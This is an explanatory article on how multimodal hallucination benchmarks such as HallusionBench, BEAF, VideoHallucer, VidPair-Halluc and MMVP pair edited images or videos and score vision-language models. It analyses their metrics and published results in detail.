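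qAcc is harder than ordinary pair accuracy because its groups can be larger. Guessing by coin flip would get 25% of pairs right on average, but only 12.5% of groups of three. The 1,129 items are split into 455 groups, and if every group had two or three items, guessing would get about 19% of the groups right.

The formula for the same-answer rate, S = 2(a − J), does not work here because the groups are larger, some answers are unclear, and some edits leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, GPT-4V correctly answered "no" when asked whether a chart showed China as the third largest country by land area, but changed its answer to "yes" when the experts rotated the chart. The correct answer was still "no", so a model that gives the same answer to both versions may be right.

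### A decision tree for wrong answers

Guan and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure, either of which can produce a visual hallucination. In language hallucination, a strong language prior leads the model to draw a conclusion from memory without relevant visual input. In visual illusion, the model misreads accurate visual information. The term "visual illusion" refers to the model's mistake, not to the optical illusions that some of the images show.

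The decision tree assigns a cause by comparing two items from a control pair. The first is the original image for a visual-dependent question and the missing image for a visual-supplement question. The tree considers whether each answer was right, wrong or unclear, and in some cases whether the two answers agree. These are the routes that Guan and colleagues illustrate with examples:

| Question type | First item | Second item | Label |
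|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-dependent | Wrong or unclear | Any answer | Visual illusion |
| Visual-dependent | Right | Unclear | Visual illusion |
| Visual-dependent | Right | Wrong, same answer | Language hallucination |
| Visual-dependent | Right | Wrong, different answer | Visual illusion |
| Visual-supplement | Unclear | Wrong or unclear | Visual illusion |
| Visual-supplement | Right | Unclear, or wrong on an unedited image | Visual illusion |
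| Visual-supplement | Right | Wrong on an edited image, same answer | Language hallucination |
| Visual-supplement | Right | Wrong on an edited image, different answer | Visual illusion |
| Visual-supplement | Wrong | Right | Language hallucination |
| Visual-supplement | Wrong | Wrong, same answer | Language hallucination |
| Visual-supplement | Wrong | Wrong, different answer | Mixed |

One visual-supplement question is whether Delaware is the farthest north of four US states. Without a map, GPT-4V correctly answers "yes". It still answers "yes" when given a map on which the experts swapped Delaware and Arizona, making Arizona the farthest north. The label is language hallucination because GPT-4V repeated its answer from memory even though the edited map contradicted it.

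LLaVA-1.5 fails differently on the same question. Without the map, it answers "no" and names North Carolina as the farthest north, which is wrong. With the edited map, it answers "yes", which is also wrong. Because the two wrong answers differ, the tree labels the failure as mixed.

The visual-dependent example uses the Chubb illusion, in which two identical patches look different because of the patterns around them. GPT-4V is given the illusion's name and asked whether the center areas of the two fields are identical. The correct answer for the original image is "yes". The experts then enlarged the circle on the left, which makes the correct answer "no", but GPT-4V still answers "yes" and explains the illusion. This also counts as a language hallucination under the tree, and Guan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V has learned about the illusion but cannot base its answer on the image.

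When an edit changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", a model can change its answer to match and still be marked wrong, because the grading takes the explanation into account. When the experts shortened the vertical line in a pair of equal lines, GPT-4V correctly answered that the lines were no longer the same length, but it said the vertical one was longer. That counts as a wrong answer and a visual illusion.

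### Results from 2023 and 2024

People graded the answers of GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, and GPT-4 graded those of the other models in the table below. All figures are percentages. The column for independent errors shows the qAcc expected from a model's item accuracy if each group had two or three items and errors within a group were unrelated.

| Model | aAcc | qAcc | qAcc with independent errors | fAcc |
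|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 67.58 | 31.42 | 38.5 | 44.22 |
| Claude 3 | 56.86 | 21.76 | 25.6 | 28.61 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 48.09 | 15.16 | 17.3 | 20.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 47.12 | 9.45 | 16.6 | 25.43 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 36.85 | 7.69 | 9.5 | 8.67 |
| Random answers | 45.96 | 15.60 | 15.6 | 18.21 |

HallusionBench states in its abstract that every model other than GPT-4V scored below 16% on question pairs, but Claude 3 scored 21.76%. The statement probably dates from an earlier version of the leaderboard by Guan and colleagues, which did not include Claude 3 and where the next best score after GPT-4V was 15.16%, by BLIP2-T5. The paper also says that BLIP2-T5 and mPLUG-Owl-v2 did better than random answers on question pairs, but in its own table they did slightly worse, and only GPT-4V and Claude 3 did better.

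The qAcc of the random answers is almost exactly what independent errors predict, which suggests that the assumed group sizes are about right. All five models score below their predicted values, which means their errors are spread over more groups than chance would produce. This would be expected if the models often repeat an answer when the correct one has changed.

GPT-4V got 366 items wrong and failed 312 groups, so at least 258 of those groups (83%) contain just one error. In most of its failed groups, then, GPT-4V answered the question correctly for every other item. LLaVA-1.5 made 597 errors in 412 failed groups, so by the same calculation we can only conclude that at least 55% of them contain just one error.

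An item accuracy well below 50%, like Gemini Pro Vision's, is surprising for yes/no questions. Part of the reason may be that unclear answers to questions with an image count as wrong. If so, a low score does not necessarily mean that the model described something that is not there.

GPT-4 graded somewhat more strictly than people did. GPT-4V's item accuracy was 65.28% under GPT-4's grading and 67.58% under human grading, and its figure accuracy was 39.88% and 44.22%, respectively. Guan and colleagues call the differences negligible. That is reasonable for individual items, but one disagreement can change the result for a whole group, and four points matter when comparing models with similar joint scores.

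### Bias, consistency and diagnosis

Guan and colleagues also report several figures meant to explain the failures:

| Measure | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers minus share of correct "yes" labels | 0.066 | 0.27 |
| Share of wrong answers that were "yes" | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Images with all questions right | 44.22% | 25.43% |
| Images with only some questions right | 32.66% | 42.49% |
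| Images with all questions wrong | 23.12% | 32.08% |
| Failures labelled language hallucination | 21.86% | 25.63% |
| Failures labelled visual illusion | 46.17% | 51.42% |
| Failures labelled mixed | 31.97% | 22.95% |

The first two rows measure yes bias. Over the 1,129 items, LLaVA-1.5 gave about 305 more "yes" answers than it should have, and GPT-4V gave about 75 more.

The next three rows report a consistency test. Many questions about an image are logically related, for instance whether the left line is longer than, shorter than or equal to the right one. A model that gets only some of them right has probably given contradictory answers. Guan and colleagues therefore consider all wrong answers about an image better than a mixture of right and wrong ones, since the model may have interpreted the image consistently but incorrectly. Random answers gave a mixture for 57.51% of the images.

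The last three rows show that both models misread images about twice as often as they relied on memory. This doesn't fit well with the paper's emphasis on language priors overshadowing the image. Nearly a third of GPT-4V's failures fall in the mixed category, so they can't be attributed to a single cause.

### Original and edited images

The best-known result is the gap between original and edited images. Guan and colleagues report that GPT-4V's accuracy was 79.56% on questions with original images ("easy accuracy") and 38.37% on questions with edited images ("hard accuracy"). Random answers were 39.06% accurate on the edited images, so GPT-4V did no better than guessing.

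The two figures cannot both be percentages of individual items. For them to average to GPT-4V's item accuracy of 67.58%, about 71% of the items would have to be easy, but only 55% have an original image or no image. The scoring script, *gpt4v benchmark*, calculates both figures with functions for question pairs. A question with two edited images therefore probably counts as one question, marked correct only if the model answers correctly for both images. The published percentages support this because they fit a total of 430 hard questions (38.37% is 165 of 430), although 504 items have edited images.

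GPT-4V's accuracy on single edited images was then higher than 38.37%. If the 430 questions cover all 504 edited items and the easy questions cover the rest, the totals imply that GPT-4V got 46% to 47% of the edited items right. That is still slightly worse than random guessing, so the conclusion holds, but the drop from the original images is smaller than it appears from the published figures.

The documentation by Guan and colleagues is somewhat confusing because it defines "easy" and "hard" differently for visual-supplement questions, where "easy" means no image and "hard" means any image, edited or not.

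A bias towards "no" may help on the edited images. In most of the published visual-dependent examples, the edit changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". InstructBLIP had the highest hard accuracy of any model, 45.12%, although its item accuracy was only 45.26%. It also leaned most strongly towards "no", with a share of "yes" answers 13 percentage points below the correct share. Its lead over GPT-4V on edited images is therefore weak evidence that it detected the edits better.

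### What an unchanged answer can mean

Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) write in their survey of multimodal tests, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, that HallusionBench's tight control makes it easy to attribute errors to perception or to gaps in knowledge. The control shows that a model's answer failed to follow an edit, but it reveals much less about why.

If the two correct answers are opposite and the model replies only "yes" or "no", a model that gets just one item right must have given the same answer to both. Checking whether the two answers agree therefore adds no information for these pairs. The decision tree labels every failure on the edited image a language hallucination and every failure on the original a visual illusion, so the label only records which item the model got wrong.

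Answering "yes" to both versions of an image can thus receive either label. LLaVA-1.5 did this for the Chubb illusion, and the error is labelled a language hallucination, although its replies, unlike GPT-4V's, don't mention how the illusion works. It also answered "yes" when asked whether there are grey points where the white lines of a grid cross. The original has none (people only seem to see them), but the experts had added some to the edited version. Because LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about the original, this error is labelled a visual illusion. Its strong yes bias could explain both errors.

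An unchanged answer may also mean that the model did not detect the edit. Guan and colleagues argue against this explanation for images with edited text because the difference is obvious. But a vision encoder can produce nearly the same numbers for two images that people easily tell apart. After the experts changed the characters on an advertisement for Beijing roast duck, GPT-4V still identified them as "Beijing Roast Duck". The model may have detected the change but answered from memory, or it may not have read the new characters.

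In other examples the wording of the reply helps to decide:

- *Failure to read the image.* The experts edited a table of medals from the 2008 Olympics so that China no longer had the most gold medals. GPT-4V answered that China had 36, which is the number in the row for the United States. It was trying to read the table and confused the rows.
- *Failure after seeing the edit.* A picture of Xuanzang, the monk in the novel *Journey to the West*, originally showed him with his three disciples, and the experts replaced one of them with a girl. LLaVA-1.5 answered that the three disciples were there, "including a girl and two men". It had noticed the girl, so the encoder can't be to blame. The familiar story is a plausible explanation, though LLaVA may also just have counted three companions.
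- *No familiar image to remember.* The experts drew two grey boxes of equal size and then changed one of them. GPT-4V said they were the same size both times. It could not have memorised this drawing, so it either failed to compare the sizes or relied on a general expectation that such pictures are trick questions.

In the Chubb example, GPT-4V may have correctly answered a different question from the one the experts meant to ask. The prompt names the illusion, which is about brightness and contrast, and asks only whether the areas are "identical". GPT-4V answered about brightness and contrast, but the edit had changed the size of the left circle.

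Reversed video frames raise a similar doubt. GPT-4V said that a plug goes into a socket "in the positive sequence" of the images, whether the frames were in their original order or reversed. The tree classifies this as a language hallucination, but it is hard to see how GPT-4V could have answered from memory that this particular plug goes in. It seems more likely that GPT-4V did not use the order of the frames, and the phrase "positive sequence" may have made the question harder.

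For visual-supplement questions, the decision tree penalises a behaviour that most users would want. If a model answers incorrectly without the image and correctly with it, the label is language hallucination. The model's first answer was a false claim from memory, but the claim was not about an image, and the model corrected it when given one.

If a model doesn't change its answer to the Chubb question, asking it which of the two circles is larger could separate some of these causes. A model that answers correctly detected the edit and failed at a later step. If it says the circles are equal, the problem is probably in perception, although a strong expectation could also affect that answer.

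### How many items concern objects or attributes

Most of HallusionBench is not about invented objects like the clock on a bare wall. The shares below are rounded, and the examples come from Guan and colleagues:

| Category | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and tables | 361 | 32% | Which country imports the most gold and jewelry |
| Maps and printed text | 177 | 16% | Which state is farthest north |
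| Video frames | 170 | 15% | Whether a car is trying to park |
| Optical illusions | 144 | 13% | Whether two lines have the same length |
| Geometry and other mathematics | 108 | 10% | Whether two lines are straight |
| Posters | 89 | 8% | Whether an advertisement shows a named dish |
| Logos, cartoons and others | 80 | 7% | Whether a logo belongs to Air Jordan |

The questions about posters, logos, cartoons and the other images in the last row are the closest to questions about ordinary objects, and they make up 169 items, or 15%. If size and length count as attributes, the optical illusions can be added, which gives 313 items, or 28%. Excluding the items that have no image raises these shares to 18% and 33%.

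These estimates are rough because the categories do not group the questions by what they test. The poster category includes the roast duck advertisement, where the experts changed the printed words but not the food. The optical illusions include the grey points, which are a very clear test for invented objects. LLaVA-1.5 reported points that were not there, while GPT-4V denied the points that the experts had added and explained that the illusion makes people see them. GPT-4V missed an object rather than inventing one, but the decision tree labels this a hallucination too.

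A total score on HallusionBench is a poor measure of how often a model invents objects. Nearly half of the items concern charts, tables, maps or printed text, so better document reading can raise the score even if the model invents objects just as often. The results for each category would be more useful, but the most relevant categories have only 80 or 89 items each, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

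### Scores since 2025

Newer papers differ in which score they report. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, November 2026) gives item accuracy for several small open models: 70.95% for Qwen3.5-9B, 70.50% for InternVL3.5-8B, 67.40% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 65.37% for Gemma-4-E4B-it. Additional training on edited images raised Qwen3.5-9B to 78.21%. By this measure, small open models roughly matched the GPT-4V of 2023, though differences in grading make the comparison approximate.

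Cui and colleagues do not report qAcc for HallusionBench, although they report pair accuracy for another paired test. The same item accuracy is compatible with a wide range of qAcc values. Qwen3.5-9B's item accuracy of 70.95% corresponds to 328 wrong items. If each falls in a different group, qAcc is 28%, below GPT-4V's. If they fill as few groups as possible, qAcc is about 76%. After the additional training, qAcc could be anywhere from about 46% to 82%. The two ranges overlap, so the 7.26-point gain in item accuracy does not by itself show that the model answers more questions correctly for every version of the image. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) also reports only aAcc.

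Other results include the joint scores. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists all five of the original measures for LPOI, a training method from May 2025, on its page *Hallucination Evaluation on HallusionBench (test)*. LPOI raised the item accuracy of the model Idefics2-8B from 35.08% to 49.78% and its qAcc from 8.35% to 17.8%. These are large gains, but coin flips would score about 50% and 19%, so reporting the gains alone would hide how close the model still was to chance. Figure accuracy rose from 14.16% to 23.7%, above the 18.21% for random answers, so the trained model was probably doing more than guessing.

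Some published scores are averages. Wizwand's *General VQA on HallusionBench avg* gives 54.5 for a version of InternVL3.5 and 52.9 for a version of Qwen2.5-VL, without explaining what the average includes. These scores are about 15 points lower than the item accuracies that Cui and colleagues report for models of the same families. Averaging aAcc, fAcc and qAcc would explain the difference, because the joint scores, fAcc and qAcc, are usually much lower than item accuracy. GPT-4V, for example, has an item accuracy of 67.58% but would average 47.7 across the three. Wizwand's *Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation* lists 65.2 for GPT-5-Thinking on "HallBench" without naming the measure. That score would be far above GPT-4V's if it is an average of the three, but slightly below if it is item accuracy.

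The set of items also varies. The version of *HallusionBench* in EvalScope, a widely available evaluation toolkit, uses only the 951 items with an image by default. It calculates all three scores, but leaving out the no-image items removes the comparison that would show what a model answers from memory. It also tells the model to answer "yes" or "no" without an explanation. GPT-4V's answer that the shortened line was longer would then count as correct, because its "no" was right. But this format avoids the long replies that GPT-4 had to interpret.

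The items and their answers have been public since 2023, and Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj point out that models can memorise such static tests. Pairing the questions only partly protects against this, because a model that saw the edited map and its answer in training can get both items right without reading the map. New edits of the same kind would be a better check than the published ones.

Groups of related answers would also be easier to study if publications released models' answers to each item. Stanford AIMS's *HallusionBench* provides them for 253 models on the 951 items with images. It lists the test as not yet saturated. Readers can group those records by question to calculate qAcc for models whose publications give only aAcc, or select the posters, logos and cartoons to see how the models do on objects.

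## The same scene with one object removed (BEAF)

HallusionBench mixes many kinds of edits, but in *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) used only one. They removed an object from a photograph of an everyday scene and asked the same questions before and after (the name is short for "before-after"). A model that answers "yes" when asked if there is an apple in the original should answer "no" once the apple is gone, and its answers about everything else should stay the same.

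### How the objects were removed

Moon and colleagues made 1,727 edited versions of 500 COCO photographs. They reused POPE's present and absent objects and asked "Is there ... in this image?" about each, producing 26,118 image-question items. The correct answer is "no" for 68% of them.

The editing had three stages:

1. *Automatic removal.* One program outlined all the objects of the chosen kind, and another, called LaMa, filled the area with plausible background. Moon and colleagues widened the outlines a little, because the edge of an object often remained otherwise.
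2. *Filtering.* People checked the results for faulty outlines, leftover shadows and poor image quality. They kept the good ones, discarded some and passed on those that needed more work.
3. *Human repair.* Annotators corrected the remaining images by hand. They removed ghostly shadows and fragments such as a cat's tail, which would tell both people and models that there had been a cat.

### Four outcomes for a removed object

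The correct answers about a removed object are always "yes" for the original and "no" for the edited version. Two yes/no answers can combine in only four ways, and Moon and colleagues named each of them:

| Answer before removal | Answer after removal | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True Understanding (TU) |
| No | Yes | Ignorance (IG) |
| Yes | Yes | Stubbornness, "yes" form (SBp) |
| No | No | Stubbornness, "no" form (SBn) |

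Each score is a share of the removed-object pairs, so the four add up to 100%. True Understanding is the benchmark's name for pair accuracy. Ignorance is the share of pairs with both answers wrong, and the two forms of Stubbornness together make up the same-answer rate. These names are stronger than the scores justify, since answering by coin flip would give a True Understanding score of 25%.

### Why untouched objects matter

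The fifth score, Indecision (ID), covers objects that the edit did not touch. The correct answer about them is the same for both images, so Indecision is the share of these pairs in which the model changes its answer.

Without this control, a model could get a high True Understanding for the wrong reason. For example, it could recognise edited photographs by their slightly blurred patches and answer "no" to every question about them, but "yes" to every question about the originals. Its True Understanding would be 100%, but so would its Indecision, because it would also change its answers about the table, the chair and every other object still in the scene. A model that answers at random has an Indecision of 50%. One that always answers "yes" has an Indecision of zero, but its True Understanding is also zero, so the two scores have to be read together.

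Moon and colleagues' combined score is the harmonic mean of True Understanding and 100 − ID. It is hard to interpret because coin flips would get 33.3, while LLaVA-1.5-13B gets only 38.6 even though its answers are far more stable and more often correct.

A model that changes its answer about an untouched object may be using the surrounding objects as clues, though Moon and colleagues suggest it is answering at random. In one of their examples, removing a couch made Shikra give a wrong answer about a book that was still there. In another, removing a vase or a book corrected most of its wrong answers about other objects. Relying on surrounding objects is still a fault, but a different one from guessing. Indecision also misses errors that stay the same, such as when a model reports a toaster in both images and neither has one.

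### LLaVA-1.5-13B in numbers

LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.9% of all the items correctly, but its True Understanding was only 24.3%. It answered "yes" to both images in 72.0% of the removed-object pairs and "no" to both in 3.5%, and it got both wrong in 0.2%. Its item accuracy on these questions was therefore

24.3 + (72.0 + 3.5)/2 = 62.05%.

This is the average of 96.3% before the removal and 27.8% after it.

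With so few pairs wrong on both items, the drop from 62% to 24.3% comes almost entirely from joint scoring.

The gap between 62% and 74.9% arises because LLaVA answered "yes" more often for removed objects (72% of the time) than for objects that were never in the photograph (about 30%, as implied by the published accuracy and hit rate). Each of the 1,727 edited images has one removed object, so the removed-object questions account for 3,454 items, or 13% of the total. Most of the other questions ask about objects that were never in the photograph, and LLaVA must have answered about 77% of the other questions correctly.

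The same calculation works for the other models. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated:

| Model | TU | SBp | SBn | ID | "Yes" to removed objects | "Yes" to objects never there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 31.6 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 51.9 | 14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 61.4 | 21 |
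| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 72.1 | 39 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 72.2 | 30 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 84.7 | 34 |

Every model invents removed objects about two to four times as often as objects that were never there. This is expected if models infer objects from their surroundings, because a removed object fits the scene it came from, as a sink fits a kitchen. But leftover traces of the object could have the same effect, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

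The larger versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP do worse than the smaller ones, mainly because they answer "yes" more often.

### Comparison with VQA v2

Moon and colleagues compared True Understanding with scores on VQA v2, which has paired pictures but is usually scored one item at a time. Of the three models with a published VQA v2 score, mPLUG-Owl2 has the highest, 79.4%, but its True Understanding is 24.6%. Shikra has the lowest VQA v2 score, 77.4%, and a True Understanding of 52.7%. LLaVA-1.5-7B is in between on both.

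Moon and colleagues describe this as a negative correlation, but three models within two points of each other on VQA v2 are too few to establish one. The order is different on GQA, another set of questions about photographs, with LLaVA-1.5-7B scoring highest and InstructBLIP-7B lowest, though their True Understanding scores are nearly equal. The VQA v2 comparison does show that models with almost the same score can differ greatly when an object is removed. Shikra's developers trained it to give the locations of objects, and Moon and colleagues suggest that this helps it judge whether an object is there.

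### Newer models and old labels

*Poison as Cure* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on BEAF as part of a study on reducing hallucinations with faint image noise. Without the noise, LLaVA-1.5 had a True Understanding of 34.3%, close to the 7B model's original result. Six newer models scored between 54.8% (Qwen-VL2) and 67.0% (DeepSeek-VL2).

The newer models' errors also differ. DeepSeek-VL2 answered "yes" to both images in 17.9% of the pairs and "no" to both in 14.6%. For InternVL2 the figures were 12.6% and 21.9%, so it more often missed an object in the original than invented one in the edited version.

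Some of the double "no" answers may be correct, because BEAF takes its objects from POPE, along with the wrong labels that Neuhaus and Hein found there. If a scooter is labeled as a motorcycle, a model that answers "no" when asked about a motorcycle, both before and after the scooter is removed, is right both times, but BEAF counts this as Stubbornness. If wrong labels are as common among BEAF's removed objects as among POPE's "yes" questions (9.3%), a model with perfect vision would score about 91% on True Understanding.

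### Do the pairs predict invention in free description?

Most users ask for a description or an explanation, not for a "yes" or "no". The standard measure of invented objects in descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced for earlier captioning programs. It has two forms:

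CHAIRi = (invented objects mentioned) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIRs = (sentences with an invented object) / (all sentences)

A program searches the text for COCO's 80 kinds of object, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it or people mentioned it in their captions of the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that both sources are necessary. The annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables. People writing captions leave out many plainly visible objects.

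Moon and colleagues asked their models to describe BEAF's images and calculated both rates. Here CHAIRs is the share of whole descriptions with an invented object. All figures are percentages:

| Model | True Understanding | CHAIRi | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 23.6 | 77.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 21.0 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 22.3 | 73.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 25.1 | 78.4 |
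| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3 | 21.6 | 72.3 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 28.1 | 81.1 |

The BEAF paper cites InstructBLIP-13B as evidence that True Understanding and CHAIRi agree, since that model has the lowest True Understanding and invents the most objects. But Shikra, which has by far the highest True Understanding, invents more objects than three other models, including LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose True Understanding is less than half as high. The rank correlation between high True Understanding and low CHAIRi is 0.43 across the six models, and exactly zero without InstructBLIP-13B.

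The results in *Poison as Cure* show no link either. Zhang, Tao and colleagues had their eight models write captions of at most 30 characters for 1,000 COCO photographs. InstructBLIP had both the lowest True Understanding, 33.4%, and the lowest CHAIRi, 1.83%. The rank correlation across all eight models is about −0.14. But captions that short have room for only the most prominent objects, so the models had few chances to invent anything.

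Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, using language models to find invented objects in long answers. Across the many models they evaluated, better scores on existing benchmarks did not come with fewer invented objects in free-form text.

The evidence in favour of yes/no questions concerns individual objects. Li and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects to which it had answered "no" in POPE, and their result for InstructBLIP was similar. This is compatible with the weak correlation between models, because a model that never mentions objects it would deny can still mention many or few of the others. InstructBLIP-13B may answer "yes" when asked about a missing fork, but whether it mentions one unprompted depends on how long and detailed its descriptions are. A longer description also gives a model more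 opportunities to invent something, so CHAIRs in particular penalises models that write more.

BEAF's images would allow a more direct test, in which a model describes both versions and a program checks whether the removed object disappears from the text. Moon and colleagues show such descriptions for one photograph with people in the background. Every model mentioned the people in the original and still mentioned them after the edit had removed everyone. Running the test on all 1,727 edited images would show how often this happens.

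### Editing traces and the limits of COCO

An imperfect edit can distort the scores in either direction. If a shadow or reflection remains, "yes" is a reasonable answer, but it makes the model seem more stubborn than it is. If the filled area looks unnatural, a model might learn to answer "no" when it sees such areas. The indecision score would rise if the model answered "no" more often about the whole edited image, but not if it reacted only to the area where the object was.

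Moon and colleagues checked the removals with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The average score between the object's area and its name fell from 53.7 to 47.9. The drop is in the right direction, but it is hard to tell whether 47.9 is low enough without the score for areas that never contained the object. Many vision-language models also use CLIP's image half as their vision encoder, so Moon and colleagues suspect that part of the hallucination comes from there.

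BEAF's edits only remove objects. If a test also inserted them, the correct answer for some edited images would be "yes", and traces of editing would no longer point to "no". Moon and colleagues propose insertion and resizing as future extensions.

BEAF covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object, some much more common than others. Models most often failed to notice the removal of traffic lights, vases and remote controls, but Moon and colleagues had to leave objects with fewer than 20 removals out of this comparison. BEAF also has no questions about attributes, so a model loses no points for calling a green apple red.

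### Two questions about one video

With video, a model can also invent actions and the order in which they happen. *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a basic question about a video, whose correct answer is "yes", with a "hallucinated" question that contains something false or not shown, whose correct answer is "no". A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. The test has 1,800 questions about 948 videos and covers objects and their relations, the order and length of events, details such as counts, and facts the video does not show.

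For some pairs of the last kind, Wang and colleagues used a removal much like BEAF's. They cut the final steps from instructional videos and asked about the missing steps. The steps are realistic, so a model that relies on general knowledge of cooking or repairs will answer that the video shows them. Gemini 1.5 Pro got both answers right for 52% of the pairs about objects and relations, but only 16.5% of the pairs about true facts that the video does not show.

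The table gives overall results in percentages. The last two rows come from Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, who tested newer open systems:

| | Basic question right | Hallucinated question right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 92.8 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 74.2 | 53.3 |
| People | 90.0 | 88.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 68.8 | 49.6 |
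| EVA | 88.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |

EVA is a video agent, a system that searches a video for the relevant moments before answering. Among the newer systems, it scores highest on the basic questions and lowest on the pairs, which suggests that it accepts claims too readily.

Scores for the same model vary between publications. Wang and colleagues report 17.8% of pairs for Video-LLaVA. In *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured 27.9% before applying their method and 32.0% after. That gain is smaller than the difference between the two baselines.

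Wang and colleagues report that VideoHallucer scores correlate with caption-based measures of hallucination, unlike BEAF scores. But VideoHallucer mostly changes the claim and keeps the video the same, so the wording can give away the answer, as it can in POPE.

### Two videos with the same background

*VidHalluc* (2024) changes the video instead. The model has to answer the same question correctly for two videos that show different actions. The question might be whether the main action is a particular one. These are natural videos, so the room, the camera movement and the people can also differ.

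*No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduces VidPair-Halluc, a test that uses generated videos to keep the background nearly constant within each pair. GPT-4.1 writes a three-sentence story with a gap for the part that will change, such as whether a woman chooses or folds a dress. An image generator draws the opening picture, and an editing program changes only the foreground for the second version. A video generator then turns each version into three five-second clips, starting each new clip from the last frame of the one before. Reviewers discard pairs in which the background drifts or the foreground difference is unclear.

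This produced 1,000 pairs and 11,523 questions, about two thirds of them on spatial content and one third on time. Some pairs consist of a video and its exact reversal. Both videos contain the same frames, so a model that ignores frame order cannot tell them apart.

Huang, Chen and colleagues checked the backgrounds with several measures of image similarity. Most matched pairs scored 0.94 on a measure that compares features from an image-recognition network, while random pairs scored 0.21. For pairs in which a person is the constant part, they masked that person and got 0.81. They measured only the first frame of each clip, so the evidence that the background stays constant after that frame comes from the human reviewers.

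The score for yes/no questions combines pair accuracy with the share of videos for which the model answers every question correctly, the counterpart of HallusionBench's figure accuracy. If every pair has two yes/no questions, as the totals suggest, coin flips would get about 25% on both. The multiple-choice column gives the share of videos with every such question right:

| | Yes/no questions, combined score | Multiple choice |
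|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 58.6% |
| People | 74.3% | 79.7% |

GPT-4o did hardly better than chance on the yes/no questions, while the best models of early 2026 scored within about 11 points of people. These totals combine objects, actions, attributes and order, so they do not show whether a model invents actions more often than objects. That distinction would be useful because seeing an object can lead a model to invent an action. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video hallucination, calls this object-action fabrication and gives the example of a video that shows a dress, which a model describes as being folded although nobody is folding it.

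People failed about a quarter of the time on the yes/no score, so some of the questions are probably unclear or have the wrong answer. The answers come from the written story, and a generated clip doesn't always show what the story describes. Reviewers approved about 63% of clips from the older video generator on the first attempt, compared with about 83% from the newer one.

Most models did worse on VidPair-Halluc than on *VidHalluc*, and Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the matched backgrounds. Generated videos may also be harder for models trained mainly on real ones. A set of generated pairs with different backgrounds would separate the two effects. Questions about the unchanged background, scored like BEAF's Indecision, would show whether a model changes its answer because of the action or because the second video looks slightly different.

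## Image pairs that the vision encoder confuses (MMVP)

HallusionBench attributes many unchanged answers to memory, but the language model may instead have received almost the same numbers for both pictures. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test built around this possibility, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns). It consists of pairs of pictures that a widely used vision encoder represents almost identically, with questions about how they differ.

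### CLIP and DINOv2

The vision encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other half does the same for text. Training makes each picture's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption and less similar to the vectors of other captions. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so training does little to make the picture's vector include that detail.

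DINOv2 learned from images alone. Its training rewards matching outputs for different crops of the same image, so its features don't depend on what people mention in captions.

For both encoders, Tong and colleagues measured how alike two pictures are by the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

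### How MMVP selects its pairs

Tong and colleagues searched the image collections ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these "CLIP-blind pairs". The DINOv2 threshold excludes pictures that really are nearly identical, which would also have high similarity in CLIP.

They then looked for a visible difference in each pair and wrote a simple question about it with two options, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" MMVP has 150 pairs, so 300 questions. Both pictures in a pair get the same question but have different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

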